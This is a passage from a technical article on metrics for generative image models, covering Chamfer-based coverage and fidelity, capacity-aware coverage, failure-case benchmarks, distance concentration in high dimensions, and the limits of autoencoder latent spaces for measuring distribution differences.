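Lower values are better for both Chamfer-Coverage and Chamfer-Fidelity. In the worked example, Chamfer-Coverage is 3.44, and nearly all of it comes from the missed codes at 10 and 11. Adding the stray generated code at 30 leaves this value unchanged but raises Chamfer-Fidelity from 0.14 to 3.28, which is correct because a stray code is a fidelity problem. Since each real sample contributes its own distance, the distances also show which real samples the generator covers worst. For two sets of 100,000 images, the calculation took about 4 seconds, compared with 52 for precision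 and recall.

In one of several tests with known changes, Vashist and colleagues encoded 5,000 images with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, added noise to the codes and decoded them again. As the noise increased, the images became visibly worse and Chamfer-Coverage rose from 31.40 to 35.03, but recall stayed at 1.00 and the coverage score never fell below 0.99. This doesn't necessarily count against the two older scores, because every original had a noisy copy in the other set. No kind of image was missing, so a pure measure of coverage arguably should not have changed. Chamfer-Fidelity rose by almost the same amount as Chamfer-Coverage, which suggests that Chamfer-Coverage partly measures fidelity.

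In another test, they replaced the generator with real ImageNet photographs and increased their number from 10,000 to 50,000. Chamfer-Coverage improved from 10.57 to 9.56, while recall started at 0.52 and ended at 0.50. They count this against recall, arguing that a denser set covers the reference images better. But if coverage is a property of the generator, drawing more samples shouldn't change it, and recall's nearly constant score is the better result. They did not report the coverage score for this test, but by its formula it should rise from 0.50 to 0.83, so it is sensitive to sampling density.

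Their other tests with real photographs are harder to explain away:

- **Unequal classes.** They raised the share of 100 classes from 10% to 90% of the images, which left the other 900 classes with about six images each instead of 50. Recall rose slightly, from 0.711 to 0.740, while Chamfer-Coverage worsened from 10.09 to 11.14.
- **Copies.** They kept 50,000 images but reduced the number of different ones to 10,000, so that each appeared five times. With k = 3, an image's nearest neighbours were its own copies, every neighbourhood had a radius of zero, and recall fell to exactly 0. Chamfer-Coverage went from 10.09 to 10.53.
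- **Missing classes.** When they removed 900 of the 1,000 classes, recall fell from 0.711 to 0.362, about half of its original value, with 90% of the classes gone. Chamfer-Coverage rose to 12.99.

Chamfer distance has weaknesses too. Like the Fréchet distance, it has no natural scale, so a value of 10 means little without the value for a real set of the same size. It also depends on how far away a missed mode is. If the real codes at 10 and 11 were at 100 and 101, Chamfer-Coverage would be 39.44 instead of 3.44, although the generator would have missed the same share of the data. Nor is Chamfer distance always more sensitive than recall. In Inception features, iMF-XL/2 had a Chamfer-Coverage of 10.65, less than 1% above the 10.57 for the same number of real photographs, but a recall of 0.44, compared with 0.52 for real photographs.

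With features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, the measures rank the generators differently. IMM, generating an image in one step, has a recall of 0.38, while DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that takes 250 steps, has 0.35. On Chamfer-Coverage, where lower is better, DiT-XL/2 scores 53.91 and IMM scores 59.99. Vashist and colleagues think recall is the misleading measure, because IMM is worse on all their others. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true coverage of either model, so the disagreement alone can't show which measure is right.

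### Counting each generated sample once

*CADMA* (2026), the other critique from that month, keeps the neighbourhoods of the coverage score but changes how they contribute to the score. Suppose four of the five generated codes in the worked example were far away at −50 and the fifth was at 1. The fifth code would lie in the neighbourhoods of 0, 1 and 2, so the coverage score would still be 0.6, even though the generator had produced only one relevant sample.

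To fix this, the method lets each generated code count for only one real code. It links every real code to the generated codes in its neighbourhood, then finds the largest possible set of pairs in which no code appears twice. Capacity-aware coverage is the share of real codes that belong to a pair, which here is 1/5 = 0.2. The method also caps each neighbourhood's radius at the average radius to limit the effect of outliers.

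Two further numbers describe the imbalance. The first is the coverage score (with the capped radii) minus the capacity-aware coverage, here 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It is the share of real codes that have a generated code nearby but are left without a partner. *CADMA* calls this mode dropping, but it measures undersupply, since it leaves out modes that the generator misses completely. The second number, which *CADMA* calls mode collapse, measures oversupply. It is the number of generated codes that lie in a real neighbourhood but have no partner, divided by the number of real codes. The original five generated codes all lie near 0, 1 and 2, but only three can have a partner, so oversupply is 0.4 and undersupply is 0.

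*CADMA* tested this by gradually moving generated samples from most clusters or classes into one, and by replacing them with outliers. In each test, the score should fall linearly with the share of correctly placed samples. The average error was 0.213 for recall, 0.209 for the coverage score and 0.027 for capacity-aware coverage. It was 0.035 for Clipped Coverage, which Salvy and colleagues had proposed earlier. Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples in each real sample's neighbourhood and gives full credit only if there are at least k. It then rescales the result so that a score of 0.4 corresponds to a set with 40% good samples and 60% bad ones.

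Because of the straight line, both of these scores require more than coverage. A generator that produces a class at a tenth of its proper rate still produces that class, but it loses most of the credit for it. This is reasonable for someone who wants the right proportions, but someone who only wants to know whether anything is missing could mistake a low score for a missing mode. Undersupply can also be misread, because it rises as the generator loses a class, then falls once the class has gone entirely.

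On ImageNet, ADM, an early diffusion model, generated images near 80% of the real ones, but only 49% of the real images could each be matched to a generated image of its own. *CADMA* also compared DiT-XL/2 with a version that used strong guidance, a technique that improves individual images but concentrates them around the most typical ones. Capacity-aware coverage rose from 0.786 to 0.826 with strong guidance, even though guidance usually reduces variety. *CADMA* attributes the rise to more of the generated images resembling real ones closely enough to be matched, so the score also partly measures fidelity. The loss of variety showed up in oversupply, which rose from 0.042 to 0.145.

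The method needs real and generated sets of equal size. It also needs large neighbourhoods, because a small k gives too few possible pairs even when the two distributions match. *CADMA* used k = 70 in most tests and k = 20 to compare image generators. With k = 70, if a kind of data has 70 or fewer real samples, their neighbourhoods extend beyond that kind unless the cap on the radius prevents it.

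### Thirty checks that no score passes

New scores tend to be published with tests on which they do well. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, therefore collected the failure cases that earlier papers had reported, added some of their own, and tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity scores on all of them. Each test uses artificial data for which the right behaviour is known, and a program checks whether a score passes. In the mode-dropping tests, for example, the real data have ten clusters in 1, 8 or 64 dimensions, and the score must fall clearly as the generator loses nine of them.

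Of the 30 checks for diversity scores, recall passed 9 and the coverage score passed 13, and none of the other four scores passed more. The gap between recall and the coverage score comes mostly from checks on exact values, which typically require a score within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in extreme cases. On the 14 checks of whether a score broadly behaves as it should, recall and the coverage score each passed a different set of five. The coverage score passed the tests with an outlier and with nine clusters shrinking together, both of which recall failed. It failed a test that recall passed, in which the generator first lacked real clusters and later added new ones.

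Every diversity score failed some of the checks. In one, a single wide cloud of generated samples stretched across two separate clusters of real samples. In another, the real and generated distributions were cubes that shared a fifth of their volume, so the correct score was 0.2. No score came close to that value, and none stabilized as both sample sets grew.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score can show whether a model is good in absolute terms, and that a score can safely compare models only if the data have none of the features that make it fail. They respond to the objection that real data look nothing like these toy examples by arguing that a score that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. This is a fair warning, but the number of checks a score passes is a poor guide to which score to use, because many of the checks overlap and someone who only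 wants to rank generators can ignore several of those about exact values.

Salvy and colleagues developed Clipped Coverage partly as a reply. They accept the diagnosis, say their own tests on real images confirm it, and report that their new scores do well on the same benchmark. They rescaled the score to try to meet the demand for one whose absolute value is meaningful.

### Distances in many dimensions

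One check that all the scores failed used distributions that differed greatly in one dimension and not at all in many others. Räisä and colleagues suspect that the identical dimensions hide the difference in the remaining one, because every score relies on Euclidean distance. To see how, suppose each number in a code is independent and follows a Gaussian with a variance of 1. The squared distance between two codes of length d is then a sum of d terms, with a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, so as codes get longer, all distances become nearly equal relative to their size, an effect called concentration of distances.

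| | Code of 16 numbers | Code of 2,048 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance between two codes | 5.7 | 64 |
| Distance to the nearest of 10,000 codes | about 2.6 | about 61 |
| Typical distance if one set shifts by 5 along one axis | 7.5 | 64.2 |

In a code of 16 numbers, the nearest neighbour is less than half as far away as a typical code, but in a code of 2,048 numbers it is only about 5% closer, so even the smallest neighbourhood has a radius close to the typical distance between codes. If the generated codes are shifted by five standard deviations along one axis, they barely overlap the real ones on that axis, but the typical distance in the longer code changes by only 0.3%. The coverage score with k = 5 would still be roughly 0.85, compared with 0.97 for a perfect generator.

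Concentration can also make recall and the coverage score give opposite results. Suppose each code has 2,048 numbers, and the generated codes have the same centre as the real ones but a standard deviation 10% smaller. The real codes are closer to the generated codes than to one another, so nearly every real neighbourhood contains a generated code, and the coverage score is about 1. The generated codes are closer still to one another, so their neighbourhoods are too small to contain any real code, and recall is about 0. If the standard deviation is 10% larger, the coverage score is about 0 and recall is about 1. Räisä and colleagues include a test of this kind, with samples on the surfaces of two spheres, one inside the other. The only diversity score that passed was the smaller of recall and the coverage score, but it failed the test in which nine clusters shrank together.

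Real features are less extreme than this model because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Still, any nearest-neighbour score works better with a short code, which is another reason to prefer a small autoencoder code to 2,048 Inception features, as long as it still contains the differences we want to detect.

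## What the encoder discards

A code is short because the encoder has dropped part of its input. Two general inequalities show what we can still conclude from the rest.

### Encoding can hide a difference but can't create one

Let P be the distribution of the real data, Q that of the generated data, and E(P) and E(Q) the distributions of their codes. A divergence D, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how easy it is to tell two distributions apart. The data-processing inequality is

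D(E(P), E(Q)) ≤ D(P, Q)

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to distinguish. Anyone who can tell the codes apart can also tell the data apart by encoding them first.

Wasserstein distances have units, so they need an extra constant. Suppose two codes are never more than L times as far apart as the inputs they came from (the encoder is then called L-Lipschitz). The bound, which *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) states for any such map, is

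W(E(P), E(Q)) ≤ L · W(P, Q)

To see why, we can take the optimal plan for moving the generated data onto the real data and encode both ends of every move. This gives a valid plan for moving the codes, in which each move is at most L times as long as before. An encoder with L = 10 can therefore make the distance between the two distributions up to ten times larger, but a distance of zero stays zero.

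Because the Fréchet distance never exceeds the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, √FD/L is a lower limit on the distance between the real and generated data. If FD is 0.25 and L is 1, the two distributions are at least 0.5 apart, provided that the 0.25 isn't sampling error. FD gives no upper limit, because it can be 0 however far apart the distributions are.

*Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) proves that a divergence keeps its full value after encoding if the encoder is reversible. The value is also preserved if the code alone is enough to compute how much likelier a sample is under the real distribution than under the generated one. An encoder can therefore safely discard any information that the generator reproduces correctly given the code, but another generator may get that same information wrong. A guarantee for every generator requires an injective encoder,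 one that gives distinct inputs distinct codes, across both real and generated data.

*MMD GAN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2017) relies on the encoder being injective when it trains a generator with maximum mean discrepancy on codes. If the encoder is injective, a characteristic kernel remains characteristic when applied to the codes, so a discrepancy of zero still means that the real and generated distributions match. To encourage injectivity, Li and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct both real and generated images. The usual evaluation procedure trains the autoencoder on real data only, so even perfect reconstruction of that data would not show that the encoder keeps generated samples distinct. The GAN also trained successfully without the reconstruction term, but producing good images does not guarantee that the distributions match.

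### A linear example

Suppose the data have two independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviations 3 and 1, and the encoder outputs the first coordinate and drops the second. This encoder is optimal for a linear autoencoder with a one-number code and squared error. The best solution in that setting is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the direction of greatest variance. Here that direction is the first coordinate, which holds 9/10 of the total variance.

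Generator A reproduces the first coordinate perfectly but always sets the second to 0. Generator B reproduces the second perfectly but gives the first a standard deviation of 2.5. Because the coordinates are independent, their contributions to the Fréchet distance add.

| | Distance between codes | Distance between data |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0 | (1 − 0)² = 1 |
| Generator B | (3 − 2.5)² = 0.25 | (3 − 2.5)² = 0.25 |

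A ranks first on the codes, with a perfect score, even though B is better by a factor of four on the data itself. Neither more samples nor a better statistic would help, because A's codes have exactly the same distribution as the codes of the real data.

### What reconstruction loss keeps

Deep autoencoders aren't linear, but reconstruction loss has a similar effect on them. Squared pixel error rewards the encoder for recording whatever changes many pixels by a large amount, such as overall brightness or the colour of the background. Small or faint details, such as the strokes that distinguish a 4 from a 9, contribute little to the loss.

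Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how poorly pixel variance can match what matters for recognising objects. They filtered TinyImageNet photographs to keep only certain directions of pixel variance, then trained a classifier on the filtered images. It reached 45% accuracy with the top directions, which explain 90% of the variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which explain only 20%. The autoencoders they tested also learned the high-variance directions first and the others far more slowly, so reconstructions can look good long before the latent code contains the details needed for recognition.

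A low reconstruction loss doesn't show which details the code contains. Balestriero and LeCun trained two autoencoders on photographs of ten kinds of object, one with an additional classification loss. The two autoencoders had the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but a classifier could reach almost 90% accuracy from one set of codes and only about 50% from the other.

The mismatch depends on the data. For images without backgrounds, such as handwritten digits, reconstruction and classification need much the same information, and even short codes can hold it. The mismatch grows with more detailed photographs and finer classes. Results on MNIST therefore warrant caution, because an autoencoder metric is likely to look best there.

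Corrupting the input during training may help, depending on the type of corruption. In a linear analysis, masking can bring the code closer to what classification needs, though the best mask varies between datasets. Adding Gaussian noise makes no difference in the same analysis. A denoising autoencoder is therefore not necessarily better than a plain one for measuring content.

Later work has made the conclusion less one-sided. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains a network to give two altered versions of the same image similar codes. In the paper's linear theory, reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant part of the data is weak, and joint embedding is preferable when it is strong. Its experiments with deep networks are consistent with the second result. As image corruption went from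 mild to severe, classification accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder and 10.5% for DINO, a joint-embedding network.

Both studies evaluate codes by classification, which doesn't measure coverage. The background is irrelevant to classifying an image as a dog, but a generator that puts every dog on the same lawn has lost variety, and a code that records backgrounds would reveal that loss. The studies do show that reconstruction loss allocates the code by variance, whether or not that suits the evaluation.

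Variational autoencoders can drop low-variance content even when the code has room for it. Some of their latent numbers may carry no information about the input, a failure called posterior collapse. *Don't Blame the ELBO!* (Lucas, Tucker et al., 2019) explains this failure using a linear variational autoencoder, which corresponds to a probabilistic version of PCA. In this model, the code leaves out any direction with less variance than the assumed noise. In the example above, if the assumed noise variance exceeds 1, the second coordinate disappears even from a code of two numbers.

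### Changing the loss changes what survives

One remedy is to compare the input and its reconstruction in a feature space instead of pixel by pixel. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues, 2016) uses features from a GAN's discriminator network. The resulting loss is fairly insensitive to small shifts, so the encoder gains little by recording the exact position of every stripe or hair and can use the latent space for other information.

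In the linear example, suppose the new loss multiplies errors in the second coordinate by 4 before squaring them. The second coordinate now counts as if it had a standard deviation of 4, so a one-number code keeps it and drops the first. The distance between codes becomes 1 for generator A and 0 for generator B. This ranks the generators correctly but no longer detects B's fault. A perceptual loss changes which information the encoder discards, but only a longer code or more regular data can reduce the amount.

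The encoder may also discard visible detail. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) applies the data-processing inequality to image quality and points out that training for recognition makes features ignore changes in texture and sharpness, to which people are sensitive. A loss computed on such features does little to make the encoder record those changes.

A sharp reconstruction does not prove that the code contains the original image's detail. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) freezes DINOv2 as the encoder and trains only a decoder. The FID between the original images and their reconstructions is 0.49, better than for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. But *DecQ* (2026) reports that an autoencoder of this type has a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of only 19.13 decibels, or a typical pixel error of 11% of the full brightness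 range. The decoder probably fills in plausible detail that is missing from the code. *DecQ* adds eight small vectors to carry fine detail, which raises the PSNR to 22.76 decibels, an error of about 7%.

Researchers can test directly whether an autoencoder preserves the content that matters for their application. *TokBench* (2025) does this for text and faces by passing images through an autoencoder, then checking whether software can still read the words and whether the faces are still recognizable as the same people. Small text and small faces are especially hard to preserve, as expected with a loss that counts pixels. *InsightTok* (2026), an autoencoder designed for text and faces, outperformed the other codebook-based autoencoders on every text and face measure in the benchmark, so how much detail is lost depends at least partly on the autoencoder's design.

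### Samples unlike the training data

The encoder can also discard information about generated samples that differ from its training data, because the training loss doesn't constrain how it encodes them. In the linear example, the points (2, 0) and (2, 1000) both have the code 2, so the code can't be used to distinguish the ordinary first sample from the absurd second one. The gesture autoencoder that smoothed away sudden jerks had the same problem.

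Much of the evidence comes from anomaly detection, where an autoencoder trained on normal data often rebuilds other data quite well, even though researchers hope it will fail to. *OCGAN* (2019) describes an autoencoder trained only on handwritten eights that also represents ones. Some of the images decoded along a path between the codes of two eights look like a one. *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021) reports that such a network also implicitly learns threes, sixes and sevens. If the real data were all eights and a generator produced some ones, the codes of those ones could well land among the real codes.

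Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, trained an autoencoder on fours, fives and sevens and then gave it the other digits. Eights came back with large errors, but their codes lay close to those of fives. Ones had the opposite result, with small errors. The paper's geometric explanation is that training requires the decoder to be able to produce the normal digits but doesn't stop it from producing images in between, and ones apparently fall among those.

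Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, searched for the worst cases by decoding points from all over the latent space and measuring how well the autoencoder rebuilt each decoded image. They used the same three digits and a code of two numbers. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the best-rebuilt real digit had an error of 8.47. With an autoencoder for zeros and ones, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while real digits had errors of at least 1.61.

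A latent distance could detect the first image, because its code was well away from the real ones. The blend would be much harder to detect, since its code lay where the zeros and ones meet. Bouman and Heskes found both images by deliberate search, and other random seeds or choices of digits didn't always produce such images, so these examples don't show how often an ordinary generator would run into the problem. They do show that the problem can occur even when the autoencoder performs well on real data.

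### Adding reconstruction error to the comparison

The encoder maps both (2, 0) and (2, 1000) to the code 2, so the code alone can't distinguish them. The decoder turns 2 back into (2, 0), which gives (2, 1000) a squared reconstruction error of 1,000,000. This suggests comparing reconstruction errors as well as codes.

The two checks complement each other. In a linear autoencoder, the code gives a sample's position along the directions that the encoder keeps, and the reconstruction error gives its distance from them. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found that reconstruction error misses anomalies that the decoder can produce but whose codes lie far from the normal ones. Adding a distance between codes often improved detection. When evaluating generators, the reconstruction error is instead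 added to the comparison of codes, to catch samples that have normal codes but that the decoder can't produce. In Michelucci's example, an autoencoder for digits reconstructed a picture of a shoe with an error just over three times that of the worst-reconstructed digit.

With both checks, a small distance can even become evidence of a match. *Lipschitz-regularized gradient flows and generative particle algorithms for high-dimensional scarce data* (2022) considers generators that produce codes and then decode them. If the autoencoder rebuilds the real data exactly, the error in the latent space limits the error in the data. For any other generator, we can allow for imperfect reconstruction with the triangle inequality. Let e(P) and e(Q) be the root-mean-square reconstruction errors on real and generated data, and let the decoder be K-Lipschitz. Then, for the 2-Wasserstein distance,

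W(P, Q) ≤ e(P) + K · W(E(P), E(Q)) + e(Q)

The first and last terms measure how far the samples must move to reach their own reconstructions, and the middle term measures how far one set of reconstructions must move to match the other. For generator A, the three terms are 1, 0 and 0, and the true distance is also 1.

The bound is much less helpful in practice. It requires the full Wasserstein distance between codes, and a Fréchet distance can't replace it. K may be very large for a deep decoder, and the bound is never smaller than the autoencoder's error on real data. Generated samples could also be missing whatever the decoder fails to rebuild in real ones.

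Looking only for generated samples with unusually high errors is more common, but it misses a great deal. The table lists three generators that get the first coordinate of the linear example right but the second wrong.

| Second coordinate | Fréchet distance between codes | Average squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | – | 1 |
| Always 0 (generator A) | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of 5 instead of 1 | 0 | 25 |
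| Right size, but never negative | 0 | 1 |

Checking for high errors detects only the generator with too much variation. Generator A has a lower error than the real data because it never produces the part that the autoencoder can't rebuild, so detecting it requires checking for errors that are too low as well. Neither check detects the last generator, which misses half of the data. Its errors have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, because the error depends on the size of the second coordinate, not its sign.

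Blurring an image can lower its reconstruction error. Yamaç and colleagues found that a variational autoencoder rebuilt sharp photographs with a PSNR of 27.59 decibels and strongly blurred ones with 37.01, so blurring reduced the squared error almost ninefold. Blur is a typical fault of generated images, and by this measure it would make them score better than real photographs. Their plain autoencoder rebuilt both sharp and blurred photographs almost perfectly, at about 63 decibels, so its error was hardly any use for detecting blur.

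Images from a latent diffusion model, which generates codes and decodes them, also tend to have low reconstruction errors. *AEROBLADE* (2024) uses these errors to detect such images, because the model's own autoencoder reconstructs them better than it does real photographs. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) measured how far an image's features move when the image passes through the autoencoder. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this measure identified 94–100% of the images from each of four Stable Diffusion versions when it used that version's exact decoder, but only 7–42% when it used a nearly identical one. A low error may therefore indicate that an image came from a particular decoder, but it doesn't indicate that the image is realistic.

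Average errors also depend on the mix of samples. *ARES* (2022) trained an autoencoder on all ten digits and found that its errors differed considerably between classes. A generator that drops a class with high errors will lower its average error, even if nothing else changes. *ARES* compares each sample's error with those of the training samples that have the nearest codes. This removes much of the difference between classes, though it can't help with a class whose codes lie among those of another.

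### Why rare modes are at double risk

Reconstruction loss is an average over the training data, so a kind of sample that makes up 1% of the data has about 1% of the influence. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the linear example, independent of the other two, which is 5 for a rare kind of sample and 0 for everything else. If the rare kind makes up 1% of the data, this coordinate has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 25 ≈ 0.25. That is less than the second coordinate's variance of 1, so a code of two numbers drops it. The code would keep the third coordinate only if the rare kind made up more than about 4% of the data.

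Because the rare samples' codes are scattered among the common ones, a generator that never produces the rare kind but gets everything else right has a latent distance of 0. The coverage score can't detect the omission either, since the rare samples have plenty of generated codes nearby and so count as covered. Collecting more rare samples for the reference set would not change this, because the encoder would merge them with the rest too.

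Yamaç and colleagues argue that a nonlinear autoencoder with limited capacity tends to keep the directions of variation that all kinds of data share and lose those specific to one kind. They prove this for linear autoencoders under certain conditions. A nonlinear autoencoder with a long enough code could keep the rare kind separate.

Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) found in *The Price of Fair PCA* that PCA reconstructs some groups worse than others even when the groups are of similar size, so rarity isn't the only cause. For a collection of face photographs, *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (2019) reports higher errors for women than for men, and giving the two groups equal weight didn't remove the difference. Balancing the training data may therefore not be enough to protect a group whose variation is different or more complicated.

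The modes that a generator is most likely to drop are often the ones that the autoencoder represents worst. *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that both GANs and diffusion models produce too few samples from regions where real data are sparse. For diffusion models, *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the training loss, which favours the most common modes.

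Reconstruction error on held-out real samples can show which kinds of data an evaluation autoencoder represents poorly, without the need for a generator. *Mining Minority-class Examples With Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) trains an autoencoder on a classifier's outputs for unbalanced data, then uses high reconstruction errors to find examples of rare classes. In the example with three coordinates, the average squared error is about 0.25 over all the real data but about 24.5 for the rare kind.

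## Whether distance between two codes means anything

Even if the encoder keeps every difference that matters, the distances between its codes may be arbitrary, because the reconstruction loss doesn't depend on them.

Let g be any smooth map of the latent space onto itself that has a smooth inverse. We can add g to the end of the encoder and its inverse, g⁻¹, to the start of the decoder. The new autoencoder then rebuilds a sample x as

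D(g⁻¹(g(E(x)))) = D(E(x))

which is exactly what the old one produced. Every reconstruction is the same, so the loss is too, but the distance between two codes has changed from ‖z₁ − z₂‖ to ‖g(z₁) − g(z₂)‖. Suppose three samples have the codes 1, 2 and 4, so that the middle one is closer to the first. If g replaces each positive code z with −1/z, the codes become −1, −0.5 and −0.25, and the middle one is now closer to the third.

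A quantity is identifiable if the data and the model family determine it, so retraining gives the same answer. Distances between an autoencoder's codes are not identifiable. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Pulling back information geometry*, make this point about generative models with a latent space and conclude that treating such a space as Euclidean is improper.

Because a warp is reversible, it does not change the exact Jensen–Shannon divergence, and a maximum mean discrepancy of exactly zero, with a characteristic kernel, still means that the two distributions are identical. The Fréchet distance, however, can change. In the earlier example, the real codes were −2, 0 and 2, the generated codes were −1 and 1, and the distance was 0. The warp g(z) = z + z³ moves the real codes to −10, 0 and 10, with a standard deviation of 5. It moves the generated codes to −2 and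 2, with a standard deviation of 2, so the Fréchet distance becomes 9.

### Stretching one axis

A simple change of scale can reverse the ranking of two generators. Suppose the real codes have two independent axes, each with a standard deviation of 1. Generator A has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first axis, generator B has 0.6 on the second, and both otherwise match the real codes. If we double every code's second coordinate and have the decoder halve it again, the decoded outputs stay the same, but B's gap in standard deviation grows from 0.4 to 0.8 while A's stays at 0.5.

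| | Original codes | Second axis doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |
| Generator B | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | (2 − 1.2)² = 0.64 |

Generator B scores better in the first column and generator A in the second, even though the generators have not changed and the two autoencoders reconstruct every sample identically.

Whitening removes this ambiguity. It subtracts the mean of the real codes from every code, real or generated, and multiplies the result by Σ₁^(−½), where Σ₁ is the covariance of the real codes. The real codes then have a variance of 1 in every direction. Transforming all the codes with an invertible matrix before whitening would at most rotate or reflect the whitened codes, which doesn't affect distances. In the example, whitening divides the doubled axis by 2, and B's distance returns to 0.16.

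Both sets must go through the same transformation. Whitening each set by its own covariance would give A and B a perfect score, because it would erase the difference in spread that we want to measure. Whitening also treats losing half the spread as equally serious in every direction, even one that contains little but noise.

Shifting, rotating or uniformly enlarging the latent space does not change recall or the coverage score, because all radii and distances change by the same factor. Stretching one axis can change both scores. Suppose a real code at (0, 0) has its nearest real neighbour at (0, 1) and its nearest generated code at (1.5, 0). With k = 1, its neighbourhood has a radius of 1 and contains no generated code. Doubling the second axis moves the real neighbour to (0, 2), which increases the radius to 2, so the neighbourhood now contains the generated code. Whitening prevents such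 stretching from affecting the scores, as it does for the Fréchet distance.

Curved warps can also change the counts, but with enough samples their effect on the coverage score averages out. In a very small neighbourhood, the chance that a real code is uncovered depends only on the local ratio of real to generated codes, which a warp doesn't change because it stretches both sets equally. A perfect generator's expected score is the same in any latent space, but for other generators the neighbourhoods must be small enough that the warp is nearly straight within them. Even 10,000 codes of 16 numbers are too sparse for that, so in practice a curved warp can still affect these generators' scores.

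### What a variational autoencoder's prior fixes

Training constrains a variational autoencoder's codes more tightly by pulling them towards a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 on every axis. Doubling the scale of one axis would move the codes away from this prior. If each code is a single number, the only smooth, invertible change that preserves the Gaussian is to flip the sign of every code, which leaves all distances the same.

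When a code has two or more numbers, curved warps are possible again. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, gives an example that rotates each code around the centre of the latent space by sin(πr) radians, where r is its distance from the centre. A round Gaussian is spread evenly along each ring of codes, so the rotation leaves the distribution unchanged. But different rings turn by different amounts, which changes distances between codes. The points (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) are 1 apart before the warp and 1.77 apart after. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that infinitely many warps preserve a prior with independent coordinates while mixing every coordinate with every other.

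The swirl can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the real codes exactly follow a two-dimensional Gaussian prior, and two very poor generators each produce only two codes, equally often.

| Codes produced | Fréchet distance before the swirl | Fréchet distance after |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) | 2.25 | 1.48 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The second generator's codes both lie at distance 1 from the centre, where the swirl doesn't rotate anything. Whitening would not change either column, because the real codes have a variance of 1 in every direction before and after the swirl.

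Hauberg's argument allows any encoder and decoder, but real networks are more restricted. Many decoders consist of ReLU units, which make the whole network piecewise linear. In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) consider piecewise linear decoders that are continuous and injective (they never turn two different codes into the same output). They prove that if two such models have a Gaussian prior and match the data distribution exactly, their latent spaces can differ only by a rotation or reflection. If the prior is a mixture of Gaussians, the two spaces can also differ by a shift and any invertible linear map, which whitening would correct for.

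This rules out an exact swirl, but a large ReLU network can still approximate one closely. Kivva and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder with a mixture prior on MNIST ten times, from different starting weights. The coordinates from different runs correlated at about 0.7 when compared directly, and at 0.91 to 0.94 after a linear realignment. Most of the disagreement was therefore of the kind that whitening can remove, though some remained.

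Theorems that assume an exact match may also be of little use for models that only nearly match. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies a family of networks that includes ordinary classifiers. Under mild conditions, if two of these networks assign exactly the same probabilities, their features differ only by a linear map. But the paper proves that if the probabilities are only almost the same, there may be no linear map that relates the features. In experiments on CIFAR-10, some classifiers of similar accuracy had substantially different features. Replacing the autoencoder with a classifier such as Inception-v3 therefore doesn't remove the problem, although everyone who computes FID avoids disagreement by using the same trained network.

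The noise in a variational autoencoder restricts warps as well. In the usual design, the cloud of codes for each input can have a different width on each axis but can't be tilted. The swirl would shear many clouds into shapes that such an encoder can't output, so it would not leave the training loss unchanged. Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki (2020), in *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding*, work out what the loss favours instead, assuming that the noise is small compared with the variation in the data. At the optimum, a short step of length δ along axis j changes the decoded sample by

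√(β/2) · δ / σⱼ

where σⱼ is the width of the local cloud on that axis and β is the weight of the penalty that pulls codes towards the prior. Steps along different axes change the sample in perpendicular directions.

This geometry is much simpler than the general objection implies, but it still isn't Euclidean. Where the cloud is half as wide, the same step between codes represents twice as much change in the data. Whitening can't correct this because it applies the same scale everywhere, and the scale needs to vary from place to place.

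### How gaps in the data disappear

The distortion is especially serious where the data have gaps. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* that a Gaussian prior has no holes, and the clouds of codes for all the data together have to fill it. Two kinds of data with nothing in between therefore still end up with codes side by side, and the decoder has to switch abruptly from one kind to the other at the border.

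Suppose half of the data are numbers very close to 0 and the other half are very close to 100. The decoder may turn negative codes into values near 0 and positive codes into values near 100. The codes −0.01 and 0.01 are then close together but decode to values about 100 apart. The codes −2 and −0.01 are much farther apart but decode to nearly identical values.

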